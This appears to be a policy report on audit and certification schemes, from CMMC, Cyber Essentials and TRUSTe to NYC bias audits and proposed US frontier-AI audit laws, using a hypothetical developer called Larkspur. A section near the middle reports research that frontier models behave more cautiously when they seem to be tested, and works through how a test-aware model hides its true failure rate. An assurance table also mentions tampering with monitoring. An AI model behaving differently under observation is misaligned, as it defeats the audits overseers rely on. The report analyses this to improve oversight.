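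One contractor, MORSECORP, gave itself a cybersecurity score of 104 in January 2021, on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant told it in July 2022 that the right score was −142. The company did not correct the figure until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it, and later paid $4.6 million to settle the case. The law already punished false claims about compliance, but that did not make the company report honestly.

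The department's solution was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The department expected 35% of its contractors to need an assessment by an approved private firm every three years, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). Another 2% would handle similar information but could assess themselves. Contractors would choose and pay their assessors.

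The CMMC scheme ran into a conflict of interest almost at once. In September 2020 its new accreditation body, which would decide who could sell assessments, advertised sponsorships costing up to $500,000. Critics called this pay-to-play. The body withdrew the offer, and its chairman and another director left the board. Some contractors also worried that directors came from companies that hoped to sell CMMC services. The final rules bar assessors from certifying companies they helped prepare. An AI law that relies on a new accreditation body should settle how it will earn its money before the body opens.

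The rules took years to finish. The Federal Register (2025) records that the programme rule took effect in December 2024, and the rule that put CMMC into contracts followed in September 2025. By then the government had published a newer version of the 110 requirements, but CMMC still used the old one. Self-assessments began in November 2025, with outside certification due a year later.

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the outside certification. It cited the cost to small companies, a shortage of assessors and complicated timetables, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026). The U.S. Small Business Administration had estimated that compliance could cost a small company $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) put the total cost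 to small businesses at more than $7 billion.

The Defense Department's 2024 estimates were much lower than the SBA's, at about $105,000 for a small company's outside assessment and $37,000 for a self-assessment. The department left out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements because contractors already had to meet them, while the SBA's figures presumably include some of that work. Replacing the outside assessment with a self-assessment saves about $205,000, or roughly a third, by the SBA's figures and about $68,000 by the department's. In either case, a small contractor that meets the requirements still has a large bill, so falsely claiming to meet them can save much more than switching to a self-assessment.

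The shortage of assessors was a more serious problem. ACRA's *Share your comments about CMMC compliance* cites the department's figures of more than 100,000 companies and about 100 accredited assessment firms. Each firm would have to assess 1,000 companies every three years, or more than one every working day. The accreditation body, now called the Cyber AB (2026), counted more than 110 assessment firms and about 2,000 contractors certified since early 2025, or about 18 per firm. Few contractors needed a certificate yet, so the firms could presumably have assessed more. The body expected to have enough capacity by the end of 2028.

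The Cyber AB argued against returning to self-assessment, which it called a failed method. It is the only body that accredits CMMC assessors, so it has an obvious interest in keeping outside assessments. It also asked the department to preserve the value of existing certificates and let assessments continue, warning that its assessors would not survive another long pause. Granting this request would help vendors, but it would also be fair to the contractors that paid for certificates early.

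Some of the Cyber AB's evidence is more persuasive because it is unflattering. The organisation has to meet the same 110 requirements, and it admitted that its self-assessment was less rigorous than the outside assessments that followed. It explained that technical staff find it hard to report their own failings to their bosses. It also criticised the paperwork, because it thought the wording that advisers had strongly recommended for passing the assessment added little to its security. The controls it found most useful were requiring a second proof of identity at login, limiting what each user can reach, monitoring logs and fixing known software flaws.

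Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, agreed in September that "compliance doesn't equal security" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). She objected that the scheme relies on checks at a single point in time and doesn't cover the machines that run production lines. More than half of the 1,100 responses to the department's consultation supported the pause. Most of those with a reason to respond were contractors or assessors, so the count is a poor guide to what would make the country safer.

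Her criticism supports better and more frequent checks, but for now contractors are mostly checking themselves again. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that contractors' scores had reached a record high, though the contractors doubted them. Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer who led CMMC in its early years, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026) that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard.

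The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, says it will inspect some contractors directly during the suspension. A task force outlined short- and medium-term changes in October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Nobody can yet say whether CMMC prevents breaches, because outside certification never became a general requirement and the 2,000 contractors that certified early were probably more careful than the rest.

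### Cyber Essentials and its insurance figures

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, asks for much less. An organisation must have firewalls, set up its devices securely, control who has access, protect against malware and install security updates promptly. The government chose these five controls because they stop common internet attacks. Some government contracts require a certificate, and other organisations can get one voluntarily.

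At the basic level, an organisation answers a questionnaire and a certifier checks the answers. At the Plus level, as DSIT explains, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's devices and systems. Certificates last a year. The basic level costs a few hundred pounds, so a small company can afford it more easily than almost any of the American schemes.

The government's official evaluation of Cyber Essentials found that the scheme protects organisations of all sizes. Much of the detail comes from asking certificate holders, who may be inclined to think well of a certificate they have paid for. *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), published by CyberSmart, which sells certification, reports that 80% of them agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack.

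Insurance claims are better evidence because they record losses rather than opinions. In her speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark said that organisations with a Cyber Essentials certificate were 92% less likely to make a claim. An earlier official figure was 80%. Clark concluded that the government could now "prove" that the scheme works.

The comparison does not prove this, because careful organisations are more likely to apply for a certificate. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* points out that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations held one. Those that did may also train their staff, keep good backups and employ a security specialist.

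Selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference. For every 100 claims by organisations without certificates, the same number of organisations with certificates would make 8. If the certificate did nothing, its holders must already have been 92% less likely to claim before they applied. If they would instead have made 20 claims without it, the certificate cut their claims by 60%, from 20 to 8, which is still impressive for something so cheap. The number they would have made without it is unknown, and the two groups may also have had different kinds of insurance.

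Clark also said that organisations that require suppliers to hold a certificate have fewer incidents through suppliers. These organisations may be unusually careful too. The government could better isolate the certificate's effect by following suppliers that certified only because a contract required it, and comparing their claims before and after certification.

Researchers at Lancaster University tested the controls differently. They took 200 known software vulnerabilities and worked out what would happen on the networks of four small companies with and without the five controls. The controls stopped or reduced the danger from nearly all of the vulnerabilities. This result does not depend on which organisations volunteer, but it assumes the controls are really in place, and it provides little evidence about attackers who use unknown flaws or trick an employee.

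### Privacy seals and TRUSTe

A certificate can do harm. TRUSTe charged websites up to $7,999 a year for a seal indicating that they respected visitors' privacy. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal, using a list of about half a million popular websites.

Edelman's data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited each site automatically. The software gave a different email address to every sign-up form and counted the messages that came back. It also used a virtual computer to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. He counted a site as untrustworthy if it failed these tests.

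| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should make a visitor more confident only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal was held by 0.38% of untrustworthy sites but only 0.17% of trustworthy ones. Untrustworthy sites had more to gain from looking safe, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out, relying mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves. It had handled 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without requiring any site to change anything.

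TRUSTe (2006) responded to an early version of the study by saying that its process was rigorous, that on average 12% of applicants failed, and that every site that passed had to make changes first. Virus Bulletin's *Web trust symbol can't be trusted* (2006) reports that TRUSTe also said many of the worst sites had since left its list. A 12% failure rate is compatible with Edelman's result if the applicants were bad enough to begin with, or if the test measured the wrong things.

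TRUSTe had a better point about the method, which measured what Edelman thought visitors cared about rather than what TRUSTe had promised to check. Its rules covered privacy policies, and a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking them. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. Complex sites can fail automated tests in more ways than simple ones, but TRUSTe's sites still did worse when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

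The rival seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely. Edelman credits it with positive but limited value. With only three bad sites out of 287, however, its advantage was not statistically significant, and it disappeared among the more complex sites. The closer examination created a backlog, and BBBOnLine later closed the privacy seal to new applicants.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had endorsed private seals in 1999, took action against TRUSTe in 2014. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had promised to recheck every site each year but had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, or less than $200 per missed check, which is probably less than a proper check would have cost.

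### What the better schemes do differently

Cyber Essentials requires the few controls that stop common attacks. The Cyber AB's list of useful controls overlaps with these, although CMMC adds far more paperwork. Larkspur could protect its weights the same way, since thieves often use the same methods to steal weights as to steal software. However, Larkspur also has to worry about foreign intelligence services, which can get past basic controls, so stopping common attacks would not be enough. There is no equally short list of reliable controls for its promise about biological weapons.

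Testing also finds things that questionnaires miss, as MORSECORP's two scores illustrate. SiteAdvisor's method was especially good because it tested what a site did to an ordinary visitor, without asking permission. An outside team could sometimes test Larkspur's public model this way, using ordinary accounts that Larkspur could not recognise. The team would still need special access to find dangers that the public safeguards hide.

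A test is less useful if nothing happens to an assessor who misreports the result. The FTC's action came years after Edelman's study, and the banks' lawsuits came after the thefts. Insurers can respond sooner, because they lose money on a bad certificate as soon as a client makes a claim. Cyber Essentials certifiers often include insurance with the certificate, which also helps the government collect claims data that other schemes lack. For rare AI disasters there may be no claims to count, so a regulator would have to rely on back-checks.

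BBBOnLine's backlog and the shortage of CMMC assessors suggest that careful checking is hard to expand quickly. This matters less for ten frontier developers than for the thousands of businesses that use their models. A legislature could require thorough tests of the developers first, and ask smaller businesses for a short list of controls they can afford.

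## Checking whether the audit measures danger

A thorough test helps only if it measures the danger that worries the legislature. An auditor who is honest, well paid and free from pressure can still spend months checking something else. Four questions help to tell whether this is likely:

1. Does the auditor examine a document, a process, a model or an outcome?
2. How well does the measure predict harm?
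3. What access did the auditor have?
4. What happens after a bad result?

Larkspur, for example, promises that its model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. An auditor could read the policy (a document), watch how staff decide whether a model is ready for release (a process), or ask the model dangerous questions. The outcome that matters is whether anyone gets real help with a weapon, and Larkspur may never find that out.

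### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and is one of the few AI audit mandates with a track record. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants or choose whom to promote must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool.

The audit centres on the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group the tool selects most often. Suppose a tool passes 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women to the next round. The impact ratio for women is 30% ÷ 40% = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

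A low ratio is a reason to investigate a tool, but it doesn't prove that the tool is unfair. If each group had only ten applicants, selecting one more woman would raise the ratio from 0.75 to 1. Still, the law deserves credit for requiring auditors to measure what happens to applicants instead of letting them just read the employer's fairness policy.

### Employers that published nothing

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

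These numbers suggest that most employers ignored the law, but employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other evidence. For example, the law applies if an employer gives a tool's score half the weight in its decision, and an interview and a work sample a quarter each. It does not apply if all three count equally, although the tool may be just as biased.

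Outsiders cannot see these weights, so they cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that the law does not cover. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An employer may also have bought an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. The fine for withholding it is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, if the city counts one violation a day. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published audit might help the people bringing it. The employers with the worst results have the strongest reason to publish nothing, so published audits are a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

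### What the published audits left out

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined all 116 audits the team could find up to November 2024. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results.

They found that 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In Wright and colleagues' smaller set, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each audit compares many groups. If an audit contained 20 ratios and each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance of at least one low ratio would be 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. An employer and its critics could therefore describe similar audits very differently and both be truthful.

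Missing information is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 400 of 1,000 white applicants and 36 of 100 Black applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, it would have selected 36 of 150 Black applicants, or 24%, and the ratio would be 0.6.

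Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of worst-case calculation and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. But the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, and the figure fell to 28% when they were assumed to have the same mix of race and sex as the other applicants.

When an employer has too few records, the law allows an audit to use "test data" instead of data from real applicants, and 16% of the audit reports relied on it. In at least one case the auditor gave made-up applicants random scores. Random scores are similar on average for all groups, so that audit would have found little bias whatever the tool did. An employer may also rely on an audit that pools data from several companies, even if little or none of the data comes from its own hiring.

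The measure can also fail when the data are complete. For tools that score applicants, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. But the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, of whom 70 are men and 30 are women. So 14% of the men and 6% of the women get interviews, and the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

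### What the auditors could see

Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In practice, the vendor often controlled the evidence. The law puts duties on employers, but most employers lease their tools from vendors, which hold the data and have no duty to cooperate.

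Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners in the second half of 2023 for *Auditing Work* (2024). One auditor described getting aggressive with a vendor to obtain data, and others said confidentiality agreements had blocked them. An auditor also said the guidance on choosing data was so loose that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick records that gave excellent results. Another said a client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women because half the population is.

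Many of the interviewees sell audits or related services, so they would gain from stronger duties on vendors. Some of the researchers had also submitted comments while the city was writing its rules. But the problems the interviewees describe match the missing and invented data in the published audits, which anyone can inspect.

Interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some thought an independent auditor could not advise clients on how to fix a problem, so they rejected the title and sold help with preparing for audits. Others saw no conflict between advising clients and auditing them independently. Some employers used another of their own departments as the "independent" auditor.

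### What followed a bad result

Local Law 144 has no pass mark. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, unless somebody acts under other discrimination laws. The law relies mainly on applicants to avoid unfair employers and on the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection to make sure that employers publish proper audits.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had found one problem in the audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. All 32 companies had published something, so neither review could find employers that had wrongly published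 nothing.

The department mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. A small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

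The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on them. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, though their account of the findings is consistent with DLA Piper's.

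Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its early priorities.

### What the law achieved

Researchers discovered the random scores and missing applicants because Local Law 144 required employers to publish their audits. Customers who receive a SOC 2 report under a confidentiality agreement cannot expose its weaknesses in the same way.

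The law also changed some companies' habits. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had begun to document their AI systems and discuss them more widely. One auditor said some clients were reluctant to share data until the first results showed a problem, and then gave full access. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had stopped using the tools. Applicants benefit only if the human recruiters who replace the tools are fairer, and no law makes employers publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

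The law created a new market for audits, though apparently a small one. Gerchick and colleagues found 44 audit reports by 11 auditors in 16 months, and Holistic AI, DCI and BABL AI produced more than half of them. Two people told Groves and colleagues that wider consulting paid better than helping clients with the audit. Audit vendors gain little from a requirement that most buyers can avoid by deciding it doesn't cover them. Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination, because nobody knows which employers use the tools or how applicants fared before it took effect.

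### The evidence behind four levels of assurance

New York's auditors at least had an agreed formula. Auditors of frontier models have to choose their own tests, so anyone reading an audit needs to know how much the auditors were able to check. The four levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 are useful for this. Their cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What the audit can still miss |
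|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; company statements; some staff | Abilities that take great skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; gaps between documents and practice |
| 2: Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
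| 3: High | Years; several million dollars a year | Every model in full; training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4: Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; computing hardware; sites open to short-notice inspection | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

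At the first level, the auditor can ask the 500 dangerous questions but cannot rule out that Larkspur has another, more dangerous model. At the second, the auditor repeats some of Larkspur's own tests and confirms that the model it is examining is the one customers use. The third level requires someone other than the developer to pay the auditor.

More documents do not always give an auditor better evidence. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. For example, an engineer might explain in five minutes why a test in the official report was too easy.

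Brundage and colleagues also warn against judging a company by one of its parts. Larkspur's public chatbot might refuse every dangerous request because a separate filter blocks the answers. But employees might use a stronger version without the filter, and anyone who stole the weights could also run the model without it. An accurate audit of the chatbot would still miss the greatest danger.

Even if Larkspur's model refused all 500 dangerous questions, its true failure rate could still be 0.6%, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of refusing 500 in a row (0.994⁵⁰⁰). At that rate, 10,000 real attempts would produce about 60 useful answers. The calculation assumes that criminals ask the same kinds of questions as the auditor, but a determined criminal would keep rewording a request until something worked.

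### Following a framework and judging it

Developers often publish a safety framework that sets out when they will release a model. Suppose Larkspur's framework allows release if the model gives useful help on fewer than 5% of dangerous questions. The model gave useful help on 11 of 500, or 2.2%, so Larkspur has followed its framework. An auditor who only has to check compliance can sign a clean report, but one who has to judge the framework itself must ask whether anyone should release a model that helps with a weapon about once in every 45 attempts.

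Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and compare its practices with regulations and industry best practice. A law may require much less, so the exact wording of an audit duty, such as the one in Illinois, matters. If auditors check only whether a developer kept its promises, the developer has a reason to promise less. Larkspur could avoid a bad report by raising its limit from 5% to 10%, or by replacing the number with a commitment to "appropriate" safeguards.

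The narrower audit has advantages, though. Two competent auditors should agree on whether 2.2% is below 5%, and Larkspur can't complain that they invented the standard. The auditors could easily disagree on whether 5% is safe enough. The Center for Democracy and Technology says there is little agreement about the main risks from AI and how they might arise. Auditors with broad discretion could impose their own preferences, and Larkspur could look for an auditor whose preferences matched its own.

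A public body is better placed than a private auditor to decide how much risk other people should bear. Until one does, an auditor can give separate opinions on whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework would prevent the harm. A reader who saw only the first opinion would then know that it didn't cover whether the framework would work.

### Models that behave differently under test

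Skilled outsiders do find important faults. British and American government testers, for example, found some that developers fixed before release. But in August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported a problem with the tests themselves. Its researchers gave frontier models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the models answered more cautiously, and reasoned longer and more critically, when the person asking seemed to work at an AI laboratory.

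The differences were small on average, but auditors may have trouble spotting them. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said this was no longer visible in newer models and that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

In a more extreme invented case, a model gives useful help in 2% of real attempts but only 0.2% of those it recognises as tests, and it recognises 80% of the auditor's questions as tests. The auditor will measure a failure rate of 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.56%, less than a third of the true rate. Asking 50,000 questions instead of 500 would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

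Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when nothing in its input suggests it is being observed. For Larkspur, this could mean examining a sample of real conversations, with protections for customers' privacy. Steinhardt objects that random samples do not let anyone anticipate new problems. A sample of a few thousand conversations may also miss rare but disastrous uses, such as an attempt to make a weapon. An auditor therefore needs both test results and real conversations, and a large gap between them would be worth reporting.

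### Filters, detectors and false alarms

Some mandates require a product instead of an audit, as the European proposal that Thorn supported would have. Vendors often advertise the share of bad material that a filter or detector catches, but that figure can hide a serious problem when bad material is rare.

Suppose a service checks one million images, of which 100 are illegal. Its detector catches 95% of illegal images and wrongly flags 0.5% of legal ones.

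| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal images | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legal images | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of about 5,095 flagged images, fewer than one in 50, are illegal. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.01%.

The same detector can look excellent in a vendor's demonstration. If the vendor tests it on 5,000 illegal and 5,000 legal images, it will flag 4,750 of the illegal images and 25 of the legal ones, so 99.5% of its flags will be right. The percentage is this high because half of the images in the demonstration are illegal, compared with one in 10,000 on the service.

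If a second detector with the same error rates checked the 5,095 flagged images, it would keep about 90 of the illegal ones and 25 of the legal ones, provided the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. Two products trained on similar images will probably flag the same holiday photographs by mistake.

Whether 5,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after each one. At a minute per flagged image, a human reviewer could check them all in about 85 hours, but she would have to look at strangers' private pictures. If the service reported every flag to the police, thousands of innocent people could come under suspicion. When a filter on Larkspur's model wrongly blocks a biology student's question, the harm is much smaller, so a legislature could reasonably accept more false alarms to stop a weapon.

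### What sellers should have to show first

Before making a filter or detector compulsory, a legislature should require evidence on these points:

- **Realistic errors:** How many harmful items does the tool miss, and how many harmless ones does it flag, when harmful items are as rare as they are in real use?
- **Independent testing:** Did someone who does not sell the tool choose the test material and keep it secret from the vendor?
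- **Evasion:** How well does the tool work against people who know about it and alter their images or requests?
- **Uneven mistakes:** Does it wrongly flag some languages, ages or ethnic groups more than others?
- **Consequences:** Who reviews a flag, what can happen to the person before the review, and how can that person appeal?
- **Added benefit:** How much more harm does the tool prevent than the service's existing measures or a cheaper alternative?

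A trial on a few services could supply much of this evidence, provided that reviewers also examine a sample of the items the tool did not flag, to estimate how many it missed. Even a large random sample may contain no very rare material, so the testers would also have to plant known examples where the law allows it.

The legislature should set the acceptable error rates before it sees the vendors' results. If it waits, it may be tempted to adopt whatever rates the best-known product can achieve. If no product meets the limits, the legislature can postpone the mandate, which gives vendors a reason to improve their tools before anyone has to buy them.

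## Comparing the mandates of 2026 and ways to repair them

American lawmakers have acted without waiting for better tests. Illinois has passed an audit law, members of Congress have drafted federal ones, and six companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors.

| Check | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act draft (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
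| Who must buy | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers | Very large frontier developers | Nobody by law; six companies promised to |
| Who may sell | A third party | Federally licensed IVOs | Federally licensed IVOs | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" |
| Who chooses and pays | The developer | The developer | The developer | The company |
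| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the law; internal controls | Compliance; whether the safety framework is adequate | Whether the framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough | Whether the company's controls work |
| Who sees the result | State officials; the public gets a summary | A federal centre; the public gets combined findings | Presumably the federal licensing body | A committee of the company's board |
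| What follows failure | An explanation and recommendations, which the Attorney General can read | Possible referral to the Attorney General | Possible emergency order if the danger is imminent | The company should fix the problem |
| Who oversees the auditor | Apparently no dedicated body | The same federal centre | An under secretary in the Commerce Department | Nobody |

Every measure in the table lets the developer choose its own auditor, so the auditor still has a reason to please the developer. The two federal texts would at least give the auditor a licence that could be revoked.

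### Illinois SB 315

The Illinois law is the only one of the four with legal force. A July 2026 analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it, although both would have to buy the audits. The companies can easily afford the audits, and the law binds their large rivals too. The first audits are due in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

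The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviation and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The law requires a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and several other subjects, but the developer writes it. Larkspur would have to include biological weapons in its framework, but it could set a loose limit for them, and an auditor checking compliance would have little to object to.

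The most valuable words for sellers in the Illinois law may be the requirement that audits be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants call their own rules for auditing accounts "generally accepted auditing standards", so an accounting firm could argue that the law expects an accountant's methods. A specialist could reply that the words have their everyday meaning, but their requirements would then be unclear because AI auditors have not agreed on any standards. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026), a newspaper column, criticizes the statute for describing "a profession that does not exist". Illinois could settle the matter before 2028 by listing the tests an audit must include.

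### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released this discussion draft in June. A new Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, review their findings and suspend any IVO that broke the rules. Each large frontier developer would have to hire an IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records and access to staff.

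The draft goes further than Illinois because the IVO would judge whether the developer's framework was adequate as well as whether the developer had followed it. But the centre's public reports would combine the findings from all the audits, so a hospital reading one might learn that two developers had failed without learning whether Larkspur was one of them.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Obernolte's office, describes it as part of the wider Great American AI Act framework. The bill would give IVOs fewer compulsory customers than the June draft, because only "very large" developers would have to retain one. PolicyRisk's *HR 9925* gives the thresholds for that category as $5 billion in revenue and $10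 billion in AI spending, and those for a "large" developer as $50 million and $1 billion, measured over the previous 36 months.

Suppose Larkspur earns $1 billion a year and has spent $8 billion on AI in three years. It would need an audit in Illinois but would not need an IVO under the July bill, even if its model were as dangerous as a bigger company's. A bill written to maximise vendors' sales would have covered companies like Larkspur.

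According to the sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the IVO would assess whether a developer's framework, governance and safeguards "achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for letting licensed verifiers decide what is acceptable instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. This makes it easier to keep up with the technology, but it also lets a private firm chosen by the developer decide how much risk the public should bear, unless the government sets a limit first.

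OpenAI supports parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, welcomed a bill that would build "a competitive marketplace of independent verifiers".

According to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, the July version would have overridden state laws imposing new duties on auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting, which gave large developers another possible reason to like it. Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the revised version would not override stronger state laws, but would set no binding federal safety standards, so if IVOs keep their July role, they will have to supply the standard themselves.

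### The White House accord

The accord is less than 400 words, which leaves little room for rules about auditors. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) notes that it has no stated mechanism for holding companies liable and that Microsoft did not sign. Trump called it "morally binding". Elon Musk, whose company signed, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord "a start".

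The external auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board, which should make sure that managers fix any problems. Desai points out that this works only if the auditor's finding reaches the committee intact. A developer might dispute a serious vulnerability or press the auditor to narrow the audit's scope, and the directors would then lack a full account of the problem they were overseeing.

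The December deadlines do little to change this. The Jerusalem Post quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. An auditor hired on 31 December could hardly finish thorough tests by then, so the committee may have little evidence at its first review beyond the company's own account.

Still, a public promise has some force. The French lawyer Eric Barbry told AFP that companies cannot simply ignore such codes, especially while demands for regulation are growing. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. It could therefore become the first draft of a law, and the vague word "auditor" would be much harder to clarify once companies had signed contracts based on it.

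### A levy and assigned auditors

A pooled levy would stop auditors depending on the approval of the companies they check. Every developer would pay into a common fund, and a public body would assign auditors for a fixed term and pay them from the fund. The experiment in Gujarat combined central assignment and payment with back-checks, and greatly reduced false reports.

Anthropic proposed part of this in a June 2026 framework for regulating advanced AI, which the Assembly committee quotes at length. Each developer would regularly engage at least one qualified evaluator. The government would provide funding, or arrange a pool, so that evaluators could work while "remaining financially independent of any given developer". The framework also suggests funding for new organisations that want to become evaluators.

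Anthropic's proposal would remove much of the pressure that fees put on evaluators, and the company deserves credit for suggesting that it give up that power. But developers would apparently still choose their evaluators, so an evaluator that criticized a developer could still lose access to its next model.

A levy need not be expensive. Suppose it covers ten developers and an audit costs $2 million to perform, including a normal profit.

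| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 10 at $2 million | $20 million |
| Back-checks | 2 at $1 million | $2 million |
| Public body's staff | 15 at $300,000 | $4.5 million |
| Examinations and training for new auditors | Fixed budget | $1.5 million |
| Total | | $28 million |

Under the closed list described earlier, the five approved auditors charged $3 million per audit, so the ten developers paid $30 million and got no back-checks. The levy is cheaper because the fund pays only what the work costs. If the developers spend a total of $200 billion a year on AI, a levy proportional to spending would take 0.014%, or $28 million. A developer that spent $1 billion would pay $140,000, and one that spent $60 billion would pay $8.4 million.

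The public body would have to estimate the right fee, because auditors would skip tests if it were too low and the rent would return if it were too high. Inviting bids for a precisely described set of tests would help, though the lowest bidder may be the one planning to do the least.

Developers have a more serious objection. Larkspur would have to show its most valuable secrets to people it did not choose, and would suffer most if they leaked its weights. It should be able to reject an auditor for a stated reason, such as recent work for a rival. The public body would have to judge those reasons, because a developer with unlimited vetoes could keep rejecting auditors until it got a lenient one. People would also try to influence whoever assigns the auditors. Choosing at random among qualified firms would leave that person with fewer favors to grant.

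### Back-checks and penalties

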